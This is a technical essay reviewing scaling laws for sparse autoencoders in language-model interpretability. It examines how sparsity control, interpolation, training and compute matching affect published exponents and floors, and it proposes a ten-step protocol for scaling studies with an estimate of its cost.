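An autoencoder can lower its error by having more latents or by using more of them at once. A curve of error against width therefore isolates the effect of width only if the number of active latents, L0, is the same at every point. TopK autoencoders guarantee this. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, researchers usually train at several penalty weights and interpolate to a common L0. This makes the errors comparable, but the common L0 may still be wrong for some or all widths.

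### Why sparsity drifts

Gao and colleagues think that using exactly k latents on every token, as TopK does, is probably suboptimal, and that fixing only the average would be better. BatchTopK fixes the average during training by keeping the b × k largest activations in a batch of b tokens. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains that a single threshold replaces the batch rule after training, so L0 has to be measured again on new text.

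An L1 penalty depends on the total activation, not on how many latents share it. If two latents have the same direction, activating one at 1.0 gives the same reconstruction and penalty as activating both at 0.5, but L0 is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Wide autoencoders have more near-duplicate latents that can share an activation this way, which raises L0. They may also have latents for whole combinations of features, which lowers it. It is therefore hard to predict whether L0 will rise or fall as width increases.

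Conerly and colleagues warn in the April 2024 Transformer Circuits Thread update that L0 "can be unstable". In the earlier example, halving the latents and doubling the training barely changed the loss but cut L0 by 30 per cent. According to OpenAI's joint law, a 30 per cent cut in k, from 50 to 35, raises the loss by 6 per cent at 131,072 latents.

The table shows what happens to a scaling curve if L0 starts at 50 and changes by 30 per cent with each eightfold increase in width, from 16,384 to 131,072 to 1,048,576. The losses come from the joint law.

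| L0 at the three widths | Loss at the widest | No-floor exponent | With-floor exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 35, 24.5 | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.327 | 0.092 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 50, 65, 84.5 | 0.298 | 0.115 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

### What a curve at fixed penalty weight measures

Anthropic's 2024 scaling curves show how the total training loss falls as compute increases at a fixed penalty weight, while L0 can differ between autoencoders. Their exponent therefore isn't comparable with one from a TopK curve at fixed k.

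Plotting only the squared error from such runs doesn't solve the problem. If the error falls as n^(−α) at fixed L0 and as L0^(−σ) at fixed width, and L0 itself changes as n^δ, then the measured exponent is

α_measured = α + σδ

If L0 falls by 30 per cent with each eightfold increase in width, δ is about −0.17. The joint law gives σ = 0.16 at k = 50 and 131,072 latents, so the measured exponent is about 0.03 too low.

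JumpReLU autoencoders have the same problem, since a penalty weight also controls their L0. In a synthetic test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of weights gave almost the same L0, close to the true number of active features. This leaves few autoencoders at other sparsities to interpolate between. *SynthSAEBench* avoids interpolation by adjusting the weight automatically during training until L0 reaches a target. Autoencoders of different widths should then finish training with the same L0, though the weight may change differently along the way.

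### Interpolating to a common L0

Gao and colleagues trained their ReLU baselines at several penalty weights, plotted error against L0 on logarithmic axes, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The accuracy of this interpolation depends on the spacing of the points. Anthropic's April update lists results for penalty weights of 2, 5 and 10, so the middle run can be used to check it. On the residual stream of a four-layer model, interpolating between the outer runs gives an error of 0.142 at 33 active latents, which is 13 per cent below the 0.163 measured in the middle run. For the MLP of a one-layer model, the interpolated error is 9 per cent too high.

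OpenAI's neighbouring weights differed by at most a factor of two, compared with five between Anthropic's outer runs. Interpolation error grows roughly with the square of the gap, so OpenAI's error was more likely 2 or 3 per cent. The error cancels only if the target L0 falls at the same place between neighbouring points at every width.

Interpolating to a common L0 can also turn an unstable L0 into an apparent difference in error. On Anthropic's residual stream, the error falls roughly as L0^(−0.6) between 33 and 82 active latents. At that rate, if two runs had equal errors but a 30 per cent difference in L0, their errors would differ by about 20 per cent after matching. Over an eightfold range of widths, that would change the exponent by 0.10, which is as large as the exponent that many of these studies find when they fit without an error floor. If the extra active latents are near-duplicates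 sharing an activation, the matched comparison exaggerates the difference between the runs.

Zaher and colleagues had about five or six Gemma Scope autoencoders at each layer and width. They joined the points with a smooth curve designed to avoid spurious bumps between them, and tested it by leaving out one autoencoder at a time and predicting its loss. For the 2B model, the median R² was 0.998 and 93 per cent of the curves had an R² above 0.95. For the 9B model, the median was 0.9996 and 98 per cent were above 0.95.

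These are good results, although R² makes them look better than they are because loss varies so much with sparsity. Suppose the logarithm of the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4 across the sparsities at one layer and width. An R² of 0.998 then means a typical error of 1.8 per cent. An error of that size in only one of the two widths in the 2B model would move the exponent by 0.013. At an R² of 0.95, the typical error would be 9 per cent and the exponent would move by 0.065. The test somewhat overstates the error, since leaving out a point widens the gap that the curve has to cross.

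If the target L0 lies outside the range covered by the autoencoders at some width, the loss at that width has to be extrapolated. The with-floor Gemma fits use values of k from 16 to 192. If the sparsest autoencoder at some width had an L0 of 20, the loss at k = 16 for that width would be extrapolated, and a test on points in the middle of the range couldn't show whether the extrapolation was accurate. The headline exponents at k = 50 are less likely to depend on extrapolation, because the released autoencoders run from roughly 10 to 300 active latents. The problem is clearer in OpenAI's baselines, where one variant of ProLU, a design with a learned threshold, never exceeded an L0 of 25, so its error at an L0 of 128 couldn't be interpolated.

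A single TopK autoencoder can't supply the missing sparsity levels either. When Gao and colleagues increased k after training, the error kept falling until k was slightly above its trained value, then became much worse. Each k needs its own training run, or a modified loss that trains several values of k together but slightly increases the error.

### How large can k be?

The joint law applies only when k is much smaller than d, the dimension of the activation vector. If k is close to d, an autoencoder can use nearly the same latents on every token, like the axes of a coordinate system. It can then reconstruct almost any activation vector without being usefully sparse, and adding latents makes little difference.

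Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions in GPT-2 small, where d is 768, by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fired. Dense latents appeared at around k = 256, a third of d, and were much more prominent at k = 512. The curve of error against k bent at the same point, and error was much less sensitive to width at k = 512. In the joint law for GPT-4, by contrast, error becomes more sensitive to width as k grows, with the exponent rising from 0.181 at k = 50 to 0.279 at k = 512.

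The two results may be compatible, since GPT-4's activation vectors are probably much longer. If problems always start when k reaches a third of d, k = 512 is safe for any vector with more than 1,536 entries. The Gemma fits stop at k = 192, which is 8 per cent of d in the 2B model and 5 per cent in the 9B model. But one small model is weak evidence for a general threshold, and dense latents can be a problem well below it. In the June 2024 update from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Cunningham and Conerly report that a TopK run with k = 100 had dozens of latents that activated on more than a tenth of tokens, and that most of these seemed uninterpretable.

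### Is TopK really steeper than ReLU?

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI based their claim that error falls faster with width for TopK than for ReLU on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, at an L0 of 128. That L0 is a sixth of d, so dense solutions shouldn't be a problem. They tuned the ReLU baselines well by the standards of the field, trying five penalty weights, four learning rates and two schedules for resetting dead latents, and training for about 51 billion tokens. The learning rates covered an eightfold range, enough for a 64-fold range of widths under the 1/√n rule.

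One reason for doubt is that matching L0 can change how much the autoencoders underestimate their latents' activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), explain that an L1 penalty causes this underestimate, called shrinkage. Shrinkage gets worse as the penalty weight rises. If wider ReLU autoencoders need a higher weight to stay at 128 active latents, their reconstructions shrink more, and their curve will be flatter even if their latents point in equally good directions.

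Gao and colleagues removed shrinkage after training by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and recalculating each latent's activation. This closed only part of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK, so shrinkage doesn't explain the whole gap. Repeating the correction at every width would show how much of the difference in slope shrinkage explains.

ReLU autoencoders could also sometimes do better than the ReLU baseline did. The same paper reports that training with a weak penalty and keeping only the largest activations at test time sometimes works better than training with a stronger penalty that gives a similar L0. A ReLU curve built that way might be steeper, or it might be lower with the same slope.

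Cunningham and Conerly's replication supports the claim that TopK has lower error at a given L0. They found that TopK and gated autoencoders performed about equally well and clearly beat Anthropic's standard design, even though the team had spent more effort optimising the standard one. The replication doesn't support the claim about slopes, because it reports no slopes against width. In a blind rating of 100 latents, they found no clear difference in interpretability between the designs.

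They also found that autoencoders with similar L0 values can have very different patterns of activity. The TopK autoencoder had 54 latents that were active on more than 1 per cent of tokens at k = 20 and 261 at k = 50, while a standard autoencoder with an L0 of 38 had 13.

Later comparisons mostly agree on the level of the error. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested several designs on DINOv2, a vision model, in matched bands of sparsity. At the smallest width, in the band around 32 active latents (L0), TopK left 4 per cent of the variance unexplained and ReLU left 7 per cent. The ReLU autoencoder had an L0 of 29, but if error falls as L0^(−0.6), matching it to 32 would lower its error only to about 6.6 per cent. This mismatch hardly affects a comparison between designs, but it would matter more when fitting a slope, because a 6 per cent error at one end of an eightfold range of widths moves the exponent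 by 0.03.

Matching sparsity matters far more when each architecture runs at its default settings. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which studies a model trained on the board game Othello, found that eight kinds of autoencoder had between 32.5 and 1,808 active latents at their defaults, so it retrained them at a common L0 before comparing them.

### Matching compute instead of width

Some designs use more compute per latent than others, so comparing them at equal width may be unfair. Matching compute instead of width can reverse the result. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* divides the latents among several smaller autoencoders, called experts, and sends each activation to just one of them. With eight experts, the autoencoder has about eight times as many latents for the same compute per activation. At equal compute, the Switch design beat TopK, gated and ReLU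 autoencoders. At equal width, it was consistently worse than TopK, though mostly better than the other two.

OpenAI's joint law shows how both can be true. At k = 32, it predicts that increasing the number of latents eightfold reduces the loss from 0.507 to 0.419. If splitting the latents among experts raised the loss by 10 per cent, the Switch autoencoder would reach 0.461. Its loss would be higher than that of a TopK autoencoder of the same width, but 9 per cent lower than that of one with the same compute.

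Slopes can be even more misleading. Adding experts to an autoencoder keeps lowering its error while the compute per activation stays roughly constant, so a curve of error against that compute is almost vertical. Such autoencoders do use up to 128 times less compute than ReLU autoencoders of similar performance, but the steep slope doesn't mean that their error falls faster with each added latent.

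Gated autoencoders need up to 50 per cent more compute per training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues made their baselines 50 per cent wider. Under the joint law, the extra width lowers the loss by about 3.6 per cent at k = 50 and 131,072 latents. Because the ratio is the same at every width, the widening would shift a power law sideways without changing its exponent.

Matching autoencoders by their number of learned parameters can give them such different widths that they no longer solve the same problem. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders in which each latent's direction has only a few learned entries. If one of these has 16,384 latents with 32 learned entries each in a 768-dimensional space, an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of learned decoder values has only 683 latents, fewer than the activation has dimensions. The paper's main controls therefore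 keep the width, dimension and k fixed.

### Equal sparsity can be the wrong sparsity

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features, so L0 can't be chosen arbitrarily. They built synthetic activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features, but at an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several of them.

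This mixing happens because it lowers the error. If two features often occur together and the autoencoder can use only one latent for them, adding a little of the missing feature to that latent's direction improves the average reconstruction. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder built from the true features and restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Comparing errors at matched sparsity would therefore favor the trained autoencoder over the one with the correct features.

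Too many active latents also cause mixing. In another synthetic test, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) weakened the L1 penalty so that L0 rose from 4.4 to 14.7. The error fell by more than three quarters, but the share of well-represented features that the autoencoder recovered fell from 0.77 to 0.15. TopK had roughly a tenth of L1's error at an L0 of 9 to 13, but its recovery got worse in much the same way.

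For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 from how strongly latents' directions overlap with activations they shouldn't represent. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this gave an L0 of 200 to 250, where single latents and small groups of latents were also best at detecting known concepts. Most public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. The Gemma exponents at k = 50 may therefore come from autoencoders too sparse to find the right features, although they can still accurately measure how the error falls.

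The estimate is less certain than the synthetic result, which used orthogonal features that were fewer than the dimensions of the space. The best L0 also depends on the metric. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained five architectures on data with known features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 increased, one metric of how accurately latents detect features fell steadily for four architectures but peaked at 25 to 30 for the fifth. A metric of how well the latents match the features rose gently or stayed flat.

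The right L0 may also increase with width, because a wider autoencoder can represent rarer features, which add to the number present on each token. Suppose an autoencoder with n latents learns the n most common features, and the i-th most common occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−1.18), as in the earlier examples. From 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents, the average number of learned features present on a token then rises by about 10 per cent, or by 40 per cent if the frequency is proportional to 1/i. An L0 of 50 at the smaller width would then correspond to 55 or 70 at the larger width. The joint law gives losses 2 or 6 per cent lower at those values than at k = 50. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained all their language-model autoencoders with 32,768 latents, so their results don't show how the right L0 changes with width.

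## Which published scaling claims survive these controls?

Researchers mostly cite seven claims about how sparse autoencoders scale. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first five in the table, and Zaher and colleagues made the one about layers. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a power law in compute. The table compares the runs behind each claim with the six controls.

| Claim | Learning rate per width | Convergence | Dead latents | Error measure | Site | Sparsity | Verdict |
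|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls smoothly with width at fixed k | Partly met | Met | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Holds |
| A floor improves the fit | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Holds with a condition |
| The exponent rises with k | Partly met | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met | Holds with a condition |
| TopK scales more steeply than ReLU | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met | Not met | Partly met | Untested |
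| Larger subject models scale worse | Not reported | Partly met | Not reported | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Holds with a condition |
| Loss follows a power law in compute (OpenAI) | Partly met | Not met | Met | Met | Not met | Not reported | Holds with a condition |
| Loss follows a power law in compute (Anthropic) | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Holds with a condition |
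| Exponents differ by layer and track geometry | Not met | Not met | Not reported | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Holds with a condition |

The marks depend on what each claim needs. OpenAI's unstated convergence tolerance is enough to show that error falls with width but not to establish a floor, so the floor claim is marked "partly met" for convergence. In the site column, "met" requires several layers of one model, and "partly met" means one layer in each of two or more models. Compute curves include unconverged runs by design, so "not met" for convergence is not a flaw in those claims.

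None of the three teams reports training an autoencoder to convergence at a width beyond its fitted range and comparing the loss with the forecast. OpenAI came closest, with an appendix plot that shows its best 16-million-latent checkpoint beside the L(N) law, but that run stopped before convergence. The verdicts therefore concern the direction of each trend within the trained widths. The exponents need more caution, and extrapolations beyond those widths are untested.

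### Width, floor and sparsity

The claim that error falls smoothly with width at fixed k survives. Under OpenAI's joint law, the loss at k = 50 falls by about a third between 16,384 and 1,048,576 latents, while a mistuned learning rate or a short run typically raises it by only a few per cent. The first two layers of Gemma 2 9B are among the exceptions, but their autoencoders did not train to convergence. The exponent is much less general, because it describes one layer, one k and one choice of whether to fit a loss floor.

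Adding a floor improves the fit, if "floor" means only that the curve flattens over the trained widths. OpenAI describes the improvement as substantial but doesn't quantify it, and an extra parameter can never make a least-squares fit worse. Zaher and colleagues provide a better test, using a score that penalises extra parameters. They compared the with-floor curve with three alternatives at six Gemma layers, and it scored best at five. One of the alternatives was a sum of two power laws, which can stay nearly flat over a wide range of widths and still fall to zero. The comparison is suggestive, but it was made after the filters had removed points where the curve steepened.

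Zaher and colleagues also cite Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, who studied the middle layers of the same models. They found that the part of the error that is not a linear function of the activation stayed roughly constant over a tenfold range of widths. A floor would produce this pattern, and the finding doesn't depend on fitting this curve, but it doesn't show what happens at 100 times the width.

The exponent rises with k as long as k is far below the length of the activation vector. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same rise on one of two datasets. The size of the rise is less certain. OpenAI plotted its learning-rate and token trends as averages over k, so the plots don't show whether the tuning was equally good at every sparsity. In Gemma, the strength of the interaction between width and sparsity also varies by layer.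 Curvature predicts this strength poorly for held-out layers of the 9B model, with an R² of 0.35, compared with 0.87 for the exponent itself. The Gemma fits with a floor don't help here, because one of their filters discards values of k that break the trend.

### Designs and subject models

The claim that TopK scales more steeply than ReLU has not been tested in general. Independent work supports TopK's lower error at a given L0, but the difference in slope comes from a single OpenAI comparison, at one layer of GPT-2 small and an L0 of 128. OpenAI did not report how much of that difference is due to shrinkage. It also compared the designs on GPT-4, but it was less confident in those runs, and the plot shows squared error against prediction loss and does not include width.

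Larger subject models do scale worse if k is fixed. OpenAI's models covered roughly a millionfold range of pretraining compute, so the direction is unlikely to be specific to one model. But holding k fixed matters a great deal over such a range. Suppose compute grows as the square of a model's parameter count, and the parameter count as the cube of its width. GPT-4 would then be about ten times as wide as the smallest model, and k = 32 in the smallest model would correspond to k = 320 in GPT-4. The joint law gives GPT-4 an exponent of 0.26 at k = 320, compared with 0.16 at k = 32. That difference could cancel or reverse the trend.

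### Compute and layers

Loss follows a power law in compute for a given training recipe. Anthropic's result does poorly in the table, but most of those controls matter only for interpreting the exponent as a property of the activations. A team planning a larger run with the same recipe can still use the trend. Gao and colleagues warn that their smallest models are off the trend, so even within one recipe the law does not hold below some model size.

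That exponents differ by layer seems secure, because the differences within Gemma 2 2B are probably too large for undertraining alone to explain.

The link with geometry holds only as a predictive, not causal, claim about Gemma 2's residual stream. When Zaher and colleagues repeatedly resampled the layers, a curvature measure was the best single predictor in 99 per cent of resamples for the 2B model and 95 per cent for the 9B model. However, their two curvature measures have a correlation of 0.98, so the data can't show which aspect of curvature matters.

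The fitted floors give some further support. In both models, the three layers with fitted floors rank in the same order by floor as by curvature, a match that would occur in both by chance about once in 36 tries. But if the widest autoencoders are further from convergence at curved layers, undertraining would produce the same order.

### An independent fit on text embeddings

O'Neill and colleagues provide the closest thing to an outside replication of OpenAI's width law. Their inputs were text embeddings rather than a model's internal activations. Each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage. They made the embeddings by running two datasets of scientific paper abstracts, 272,000 from astrophysics and 153,000 from machine learning, through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

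The paper reports results for TopK autoencoders trained on each dataset at five widths from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and at k = 16, 32, 64 and 128. The input vectors have 1,536 dimensions, so even k = 128 is only about 8 per cent of the input dimension. At each k, the paper fits a pure power law without a floor. The exponents range from 0.12 to 0.18, and the paper describes them as increasing with k.

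The table gives these exponents next to straight-line fits to the losses that the paper lists. For comparison, the last column gives the no-floor exponent that OpenAI's joint law implies for GPT-4 between 16,384 and 131,072 latents. (OpenAI plotted no curve for k = 16, so the first value extrapolates the law.)

| k | Machine learning, published | Machine learning, refitted | Astrophysics, published | Astrophysics, refitted | GPT-4, no floor |
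|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The exponent for embeddings of machine-learning abstracts rises steadily with k, by 0.04 or 0.05 over the whole range. GPT-4's no-floor exponent rises by about 0.04 over the same range, which is good agreement for such different inputs, although the embedding exponents are about 0.06 higher at every k. Comparing the embedding exponent of 0.18 with OpenAI's published 0.181 at k = 50 would hide this gap, because the published value comes from a fit with a floor.

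On the astrophysics abstracts, the exponent rises with k only up to k = 64. At k = 128, it drops back to about its value at k = 16 or 32. This drop may be noise. The loss at k = 128 rises from 0.1033 to 0.1048 between 4,608 and 6,144 latents, which shouldn't happen if the autoencoders have converged, and the scatter around the fitted line gives the exponent a standard error of about 0.02. The drop from k = 64 is about twice its standard error. On the machine-learning abstracts, the rise from k = 16 to k = 128 is about four times its standard error, so it is harder to dismiss as noise.

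The study meets some of the controls well. TopK fixes the sparsity exactly, the error measure has a fixed baseline, and no latents were dead at the end of training. It lacks several others:

- The learning rate was 0.0001 at every width. O'Neill and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on the final loss, but by OpenAI's 1/√n rule the largest usable rate halves over this range.
- Every autoencoder trained for about 13,200 steps, whether or not it had converged. By OpenAI's n^0.6 trend for GPT-2 small, the widest needed about 2.3 times as much training as the narrowest.
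- The widths span only a factor of four, so an excess loss of 3 per cent at the widest would lower the exponent by 0.02.
- The fits include no floor, and all the vectors come from one embedding model.

The shared training length probably makes the exponents too low, but the small datasets could make them too high. With batches of 1,024, training passed over the astrophysics abstracts about 50 times and the machine-learning abstracts about 88 times. If the losses include abstracts from the training set, wider autoencoders could reach lower losses by fitting those particular abstracts more closely.

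The listed losses also allow a rough check for a floor, since 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 are successive doublings. A floor would flatten a curve, lowering its local exponent from one doubling to the next. Three of the eight curves flatten and five steepen, but this isn't evidence against a floor. A floor like GPT-4's would lower the exponent by only about 0.005 between doublings, and a 1 per cent error in the middle loss would change that drop by 0.03.

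O'Neill and colleagues also report power laws in compute, with exponents of 0.11, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.13 as k increases. These are close to the width exponents, as expected, because every run had the same number of steps. Compute at the end of a run is therefore proportional to width, and fitting the final losses against either one gives the same exponent. The compute laws add little independent evidence.

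### How closely do the fits agree?

Other teams have published losses at several widths, often for a different purpose. The table lists exponents fitted without a floor term, all at similar sparsities. The Llama figure comes from Koriagin and colleagues, and the GPT-2 figure from Delisle and Tan.

| Subject | k | No-floor exponent | Training across widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32 | 0.09 | To convergence |
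| Llama-3.1 8B | 32 | 0.10 | Same tokens and learning rate |
| Text embeddings | 32 | 0.13–0.16 | Same steps and learning rate |
| Gemma 2 2B, three layers | 50 | 0.12–0.23 | Tokens rise slowly with width |
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22 | Same training |

Error falls with width in all the studies described so far, except for MacMillan and Ouellette's weather model at low k, where it stays flat. Dead latents or a fixed learning rate could explain this.

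The exponents agree much less well. With GPT-4's exponent of 0.09, halving the loss would require an autoencoder about 2,000 times as wide, but with an exponent of 0.23 it would require one about 20 times as wide. Some of this spread comes from differences in the sites and values of k, and some from differences in training, but the published data can't separate these effects. The close match between GPT-4 and Llama is encouraging, but the two sets of runs used such different training rules that the match could be partly luck.

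### OpenAI's two floors

Gao and colleagues published two floors for GPT-4: 0.09 for the compute curve, L(C), and 0.192 at k = 50 for the joint law, L(N). A larger k in the compute runs could explain the difference, since the floor drops as k rises, but the paper doesn't give the k for those runs.

This doesn't matter, because the joint law's floor would reach 0.09 only at a k of about 360,000. That is far too many active latents for a sparse autoencoder, and many of the autoencoders in the study have fewer latents than that in total.

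The formulas also contradict each other if both describe k = 50. A compute-limited autoencoder can't reach a lower loss than the best converged one at the same sparsity, so L(C) should never fall below the joint law's floor of 0.192. But it does so at about 0.1 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute, only slightly past the lowest losses in OpenAI's plot. At least one of the formulas must therefore fail soon beyond the range of the data.

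The trade-off between floor and exponent probably explains much of the gap. Multiplying the compute exponent, 0.084, by 1.65 converts it to a width exponent of about 0.14, which is lower than the joint law's exponent at any k that OpenAI plotted. The compute curve thus has a lower floor and a smaller exponent than the joint law, as one would expect from two noisy fits to similar curves.

Differences in learning rate and gradient clipping could also have changed the compute curve without any change in GPT-4's activations. The small models that are off the trend could shift the fitted floor, because that estimate depends on how much the curve bends over its whole length.

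The same team's two fits put the irreducible share of the variance at a fifth and at less than a tenth, so neither floor is a good estimate of how much of GPT-4 sparse autoencoders cannot capture. In both fits, a curve that flattens describes the losses better than a pure power law.

### Does a falling loss mean new features?

Even a perfectly controlled loss curve would not establish whether larger sparse autoencoders discover many new features. In the capacity model of Michaud and colleagues, loss can fall smoothly even when they discover few, so other measurements are needed.

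Wider autoencoders seem to find more of the concepts that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested for. The team assembled 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to every latent separately and kept the best score. On GPT-2 small, autoencoders with more latents generally did better. However, the tasks don't measure how many other features the autoencoders miss.

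Loss and feature quality clearly diverge as sparsity changes. Raising k always lowers the error predicted by the joint law over the range OpenAI plotted, but classification scores improved and then got worse. Simple explanations based on token patterns also fitted the latents less well as k rose. Choosing k to minimise reconstruction error would therefore favour autoencoders whose latents are worse by these measures.

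Training length can also separate the two. In OpenAI's 16-million-latent autoencoder, latents that matched the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. An L(C) curve could include a checkpoint of an autoencoder this size from before that point if it had the lowest loss for its compute budget.

O'Neill and colleagues found a similar tension in text embeddings. They had one language model write a label for each latent and another use the label to predict which abstracts would activate it. The predictions were more accurate for autoencoders with fewer latents and smaller k, even though these had higher reconstruction errors. They suggest that these autoencoders learn broader features, which are easier to label. This is plausible, and it would mean that the narrower features are real but harder to describe. They also compared latents between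 autoencoders. Some latents in the larger ones were near copies of latents in the smaller ones, some divided an existing topic more finely, and a few had little in common with any latent in the smaller ones. All three kinds can lower the loss, but only the last clearly adds a topic that the smaller autoencoder had missed.

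## What should a scaling study do and report?

None of the published studies applies every control. In a study that did, the full set of 25 runs would take only about 1.4 times as much compute as the widest run, if token budgets follow the trend OpenAI measured. The steps below are for studying how error falls with width at one sparsity, with every autoencoder trained to convergence. Most come from published work, and the rest are recommendations.

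### A protocol in ten steps

1. Choose one activation site and scale its activations the same way in every run. Gao and colleagues scale each vector to unit length so that long vectors don't dominate the loss.
2. Fix the number of active latents, k, well below the length of the activation vector. TopK does this directly, and designs with a sparsity penalty can use the automatic controller from *SynthSAEBench*.
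3. Train at least five widths, with the widest at least 100 times as wide as the narrowest. This is a recommendation. The synthetic experiment by Zaher and colleagues had five widths, but they covered only a 16-fold range.
4. Sweep five learning rates at the narrow widths, fit the trend in the best rate and extrapolate it, as OpenAI did. Then test the predicted rate at a wide width against rates about 1.4 times higher and lower. Anthropic made a similar check for Claude 3 Sonnet, although its trend was in compute.
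5. Train every width until it passes the same numerical test of convergence. OpenAI trained to convergence but didn't state its tolerance. Zaher and colleagues stated one for their synthetic data.
6. Count the live latents at every width. OpenAI's window of 10 million tokens is a common choice, but saving how often each latent activates lets readers apply a different one.
7. Measure the error in two ways on the same held-out tokens. One should be squared error divided by a fixed baseline. The other should ignore vector length, like the cosine distance that Zaher and colleagues used as a cross-check.
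8. Fit the losses with and without a floor and report both exponents, as Zaher and colleagues did for three Gemma layers.
9. Leave the widest autoencoder out of the first fit, and write down a prediction of its loss before training it. None of the main studies has done this with a converged autoencoder.
10. Repeat some runs with different random seeds, and give intervals for the exponent and floor. OpenAI published its six parameters without intervals.

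A workable rule for the convergence test is to stop when the latest doubling of the token count has lowered the loss by less than 0.5 per cent. The remaining excess over the run's best loss then depends on how that excess shrinks with the number of tokens, T. If it is proportional to 1/T, the remaining excess equals the last improvement, so it is below 0.5 per cent. If it is proportional to 1/√T, up to 1.2 per cent could remain. An excess of the same percentage at every width would raise the floor by only that percentage.

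The prediction in step 9 is a better test when the widest autoencoder is much wider than the others. Suppose OpenAI's joint law at k = 50 is correct and the widest autoencoder has 1,048,576 latents. A no-floor curve fitted to seven widths from 8,192 to 524,288 predicts a loss 2.3 per cent below the true value, while one fitted to four widths from 4,096 to 262,144 predicts a loss 3.8 per cent below it. Poor training could produce even the larger gap, so a loss above the prediction supports a floor only if further training and tuning don't lower it.

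### What the protocol costs

Gao and colleagues exploited sparsity to reduce the compute needed for most operations, but the encoder still has to compute a value for every latent on every token. If the number of training tokens follows OpenAI's trend, compute grows as n^1.65, where n is the number of latents, so doubling the width multiplies compute by about 3.1.

In a series of seven widths, each double the last, the widest autoencoder therefore takes about 68 per cent of the compute. Sweeping five rates at each of the four narrowest widths requires four extra runs per width and adds only 13 per cent to the total compute. If the series includes an eighth, wider autoencoder, the same sweep adds 4 per cent.

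The table compares four ways to choose widths up to 1,048,576. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the fitted floor if OpenAI's joint law holds at k = 50, where its floor is 0.192, and each loss has an independent random error of 1 per cent.

| Number of widths | Narrowest | Step | Compute (widest run = 1) | Standard error of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16,384 | 8-fold | 1.03 | 0.068 |
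| 7 | 16,384 | 2-fold | 1.47 | 0.054 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 2-fold | 1.47 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 4-fold | 1.11 | 0.036 |

Five widths over a 256-fold range give a slightly better estimate of the floor than eight over a 128-fold range, and they take about a quarter less compute. Extending the range downwards adds very little compute, because training an autoencoder with 4,096 latents takes about 1/9,400 as much as training one with a million. However, the scaling law must then also hold at the narrow end, and OpenAI's smallest models were off its compute trend. Extra widths within the range make a single bad run easier to spot.

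For the five-width design, the full protocol comes to:

| Runs | Number | Compute (widest run = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One at each width | 5 | 1.11 |
| Four extra learning rates at the three narrowest widths | 12 | 0.05 |
| Two extra learning rates at 262,144 latents | 2 | 0.20 |
| Two extra seeds at the three narrowest widths | 6 | 0.02 |
| Total | 25 | 1.38 |

This total covers one value of k at one site, so a joint law over five sparsities would take up to five times as much compute. Low learning rates also need more tokens to converge, so the sweeps take somewhat more compute than the table shows. The total excludes the compute needed to run the subject model to produce activations. That amount doesn't depend on the autoencoder's width, so a team should save or share activations between runs where it can.

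### Why seeds alone give intervals that are too narrow

Unexplained variance seems to differ very little between repeated runs. For *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li trained eight pairs of TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Six pairs started from different seeds, and the other two shared a starting point but saw the data in different orders. The unexplained variance ranged from 0.1090 to 0.1094 at one layer and from 0.155 to 0.156 at the next.

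A spread that small suggests a random error of around 0.2 per cent per run. In the five-width design, this would give the floor a standard error of 0.007. But if poor tuning or a short run raised the widest autoencoder's loss by 3 per cent, the fitted floor would rise by about 0.07, ten times the standard error. Repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't reveal this, because every repeat would have the same problem.

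The interval reported for the loss floor should allow for excess loss from imperfect training. A study can do this by refitting the curve after lowering each loss by the largest excess that its convergence and learning-rate checks could have missed. If those checks can't rule out an excess of 1 per cent for the widest autoencoder, the interval should include floors about 0.02 lower than the fitted one.

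The interval should also cover other curves that fit almost as well. At a fixed k, a simple search is enough:

1. Choose a floor between zero and the smallest measured loss.
2. Find the height and exponent that fit best with that floor.
3. Record how far the curve misses the measured losses.
4. Repeat for many floors, and keep those whose misses are no larger than random error can explain.

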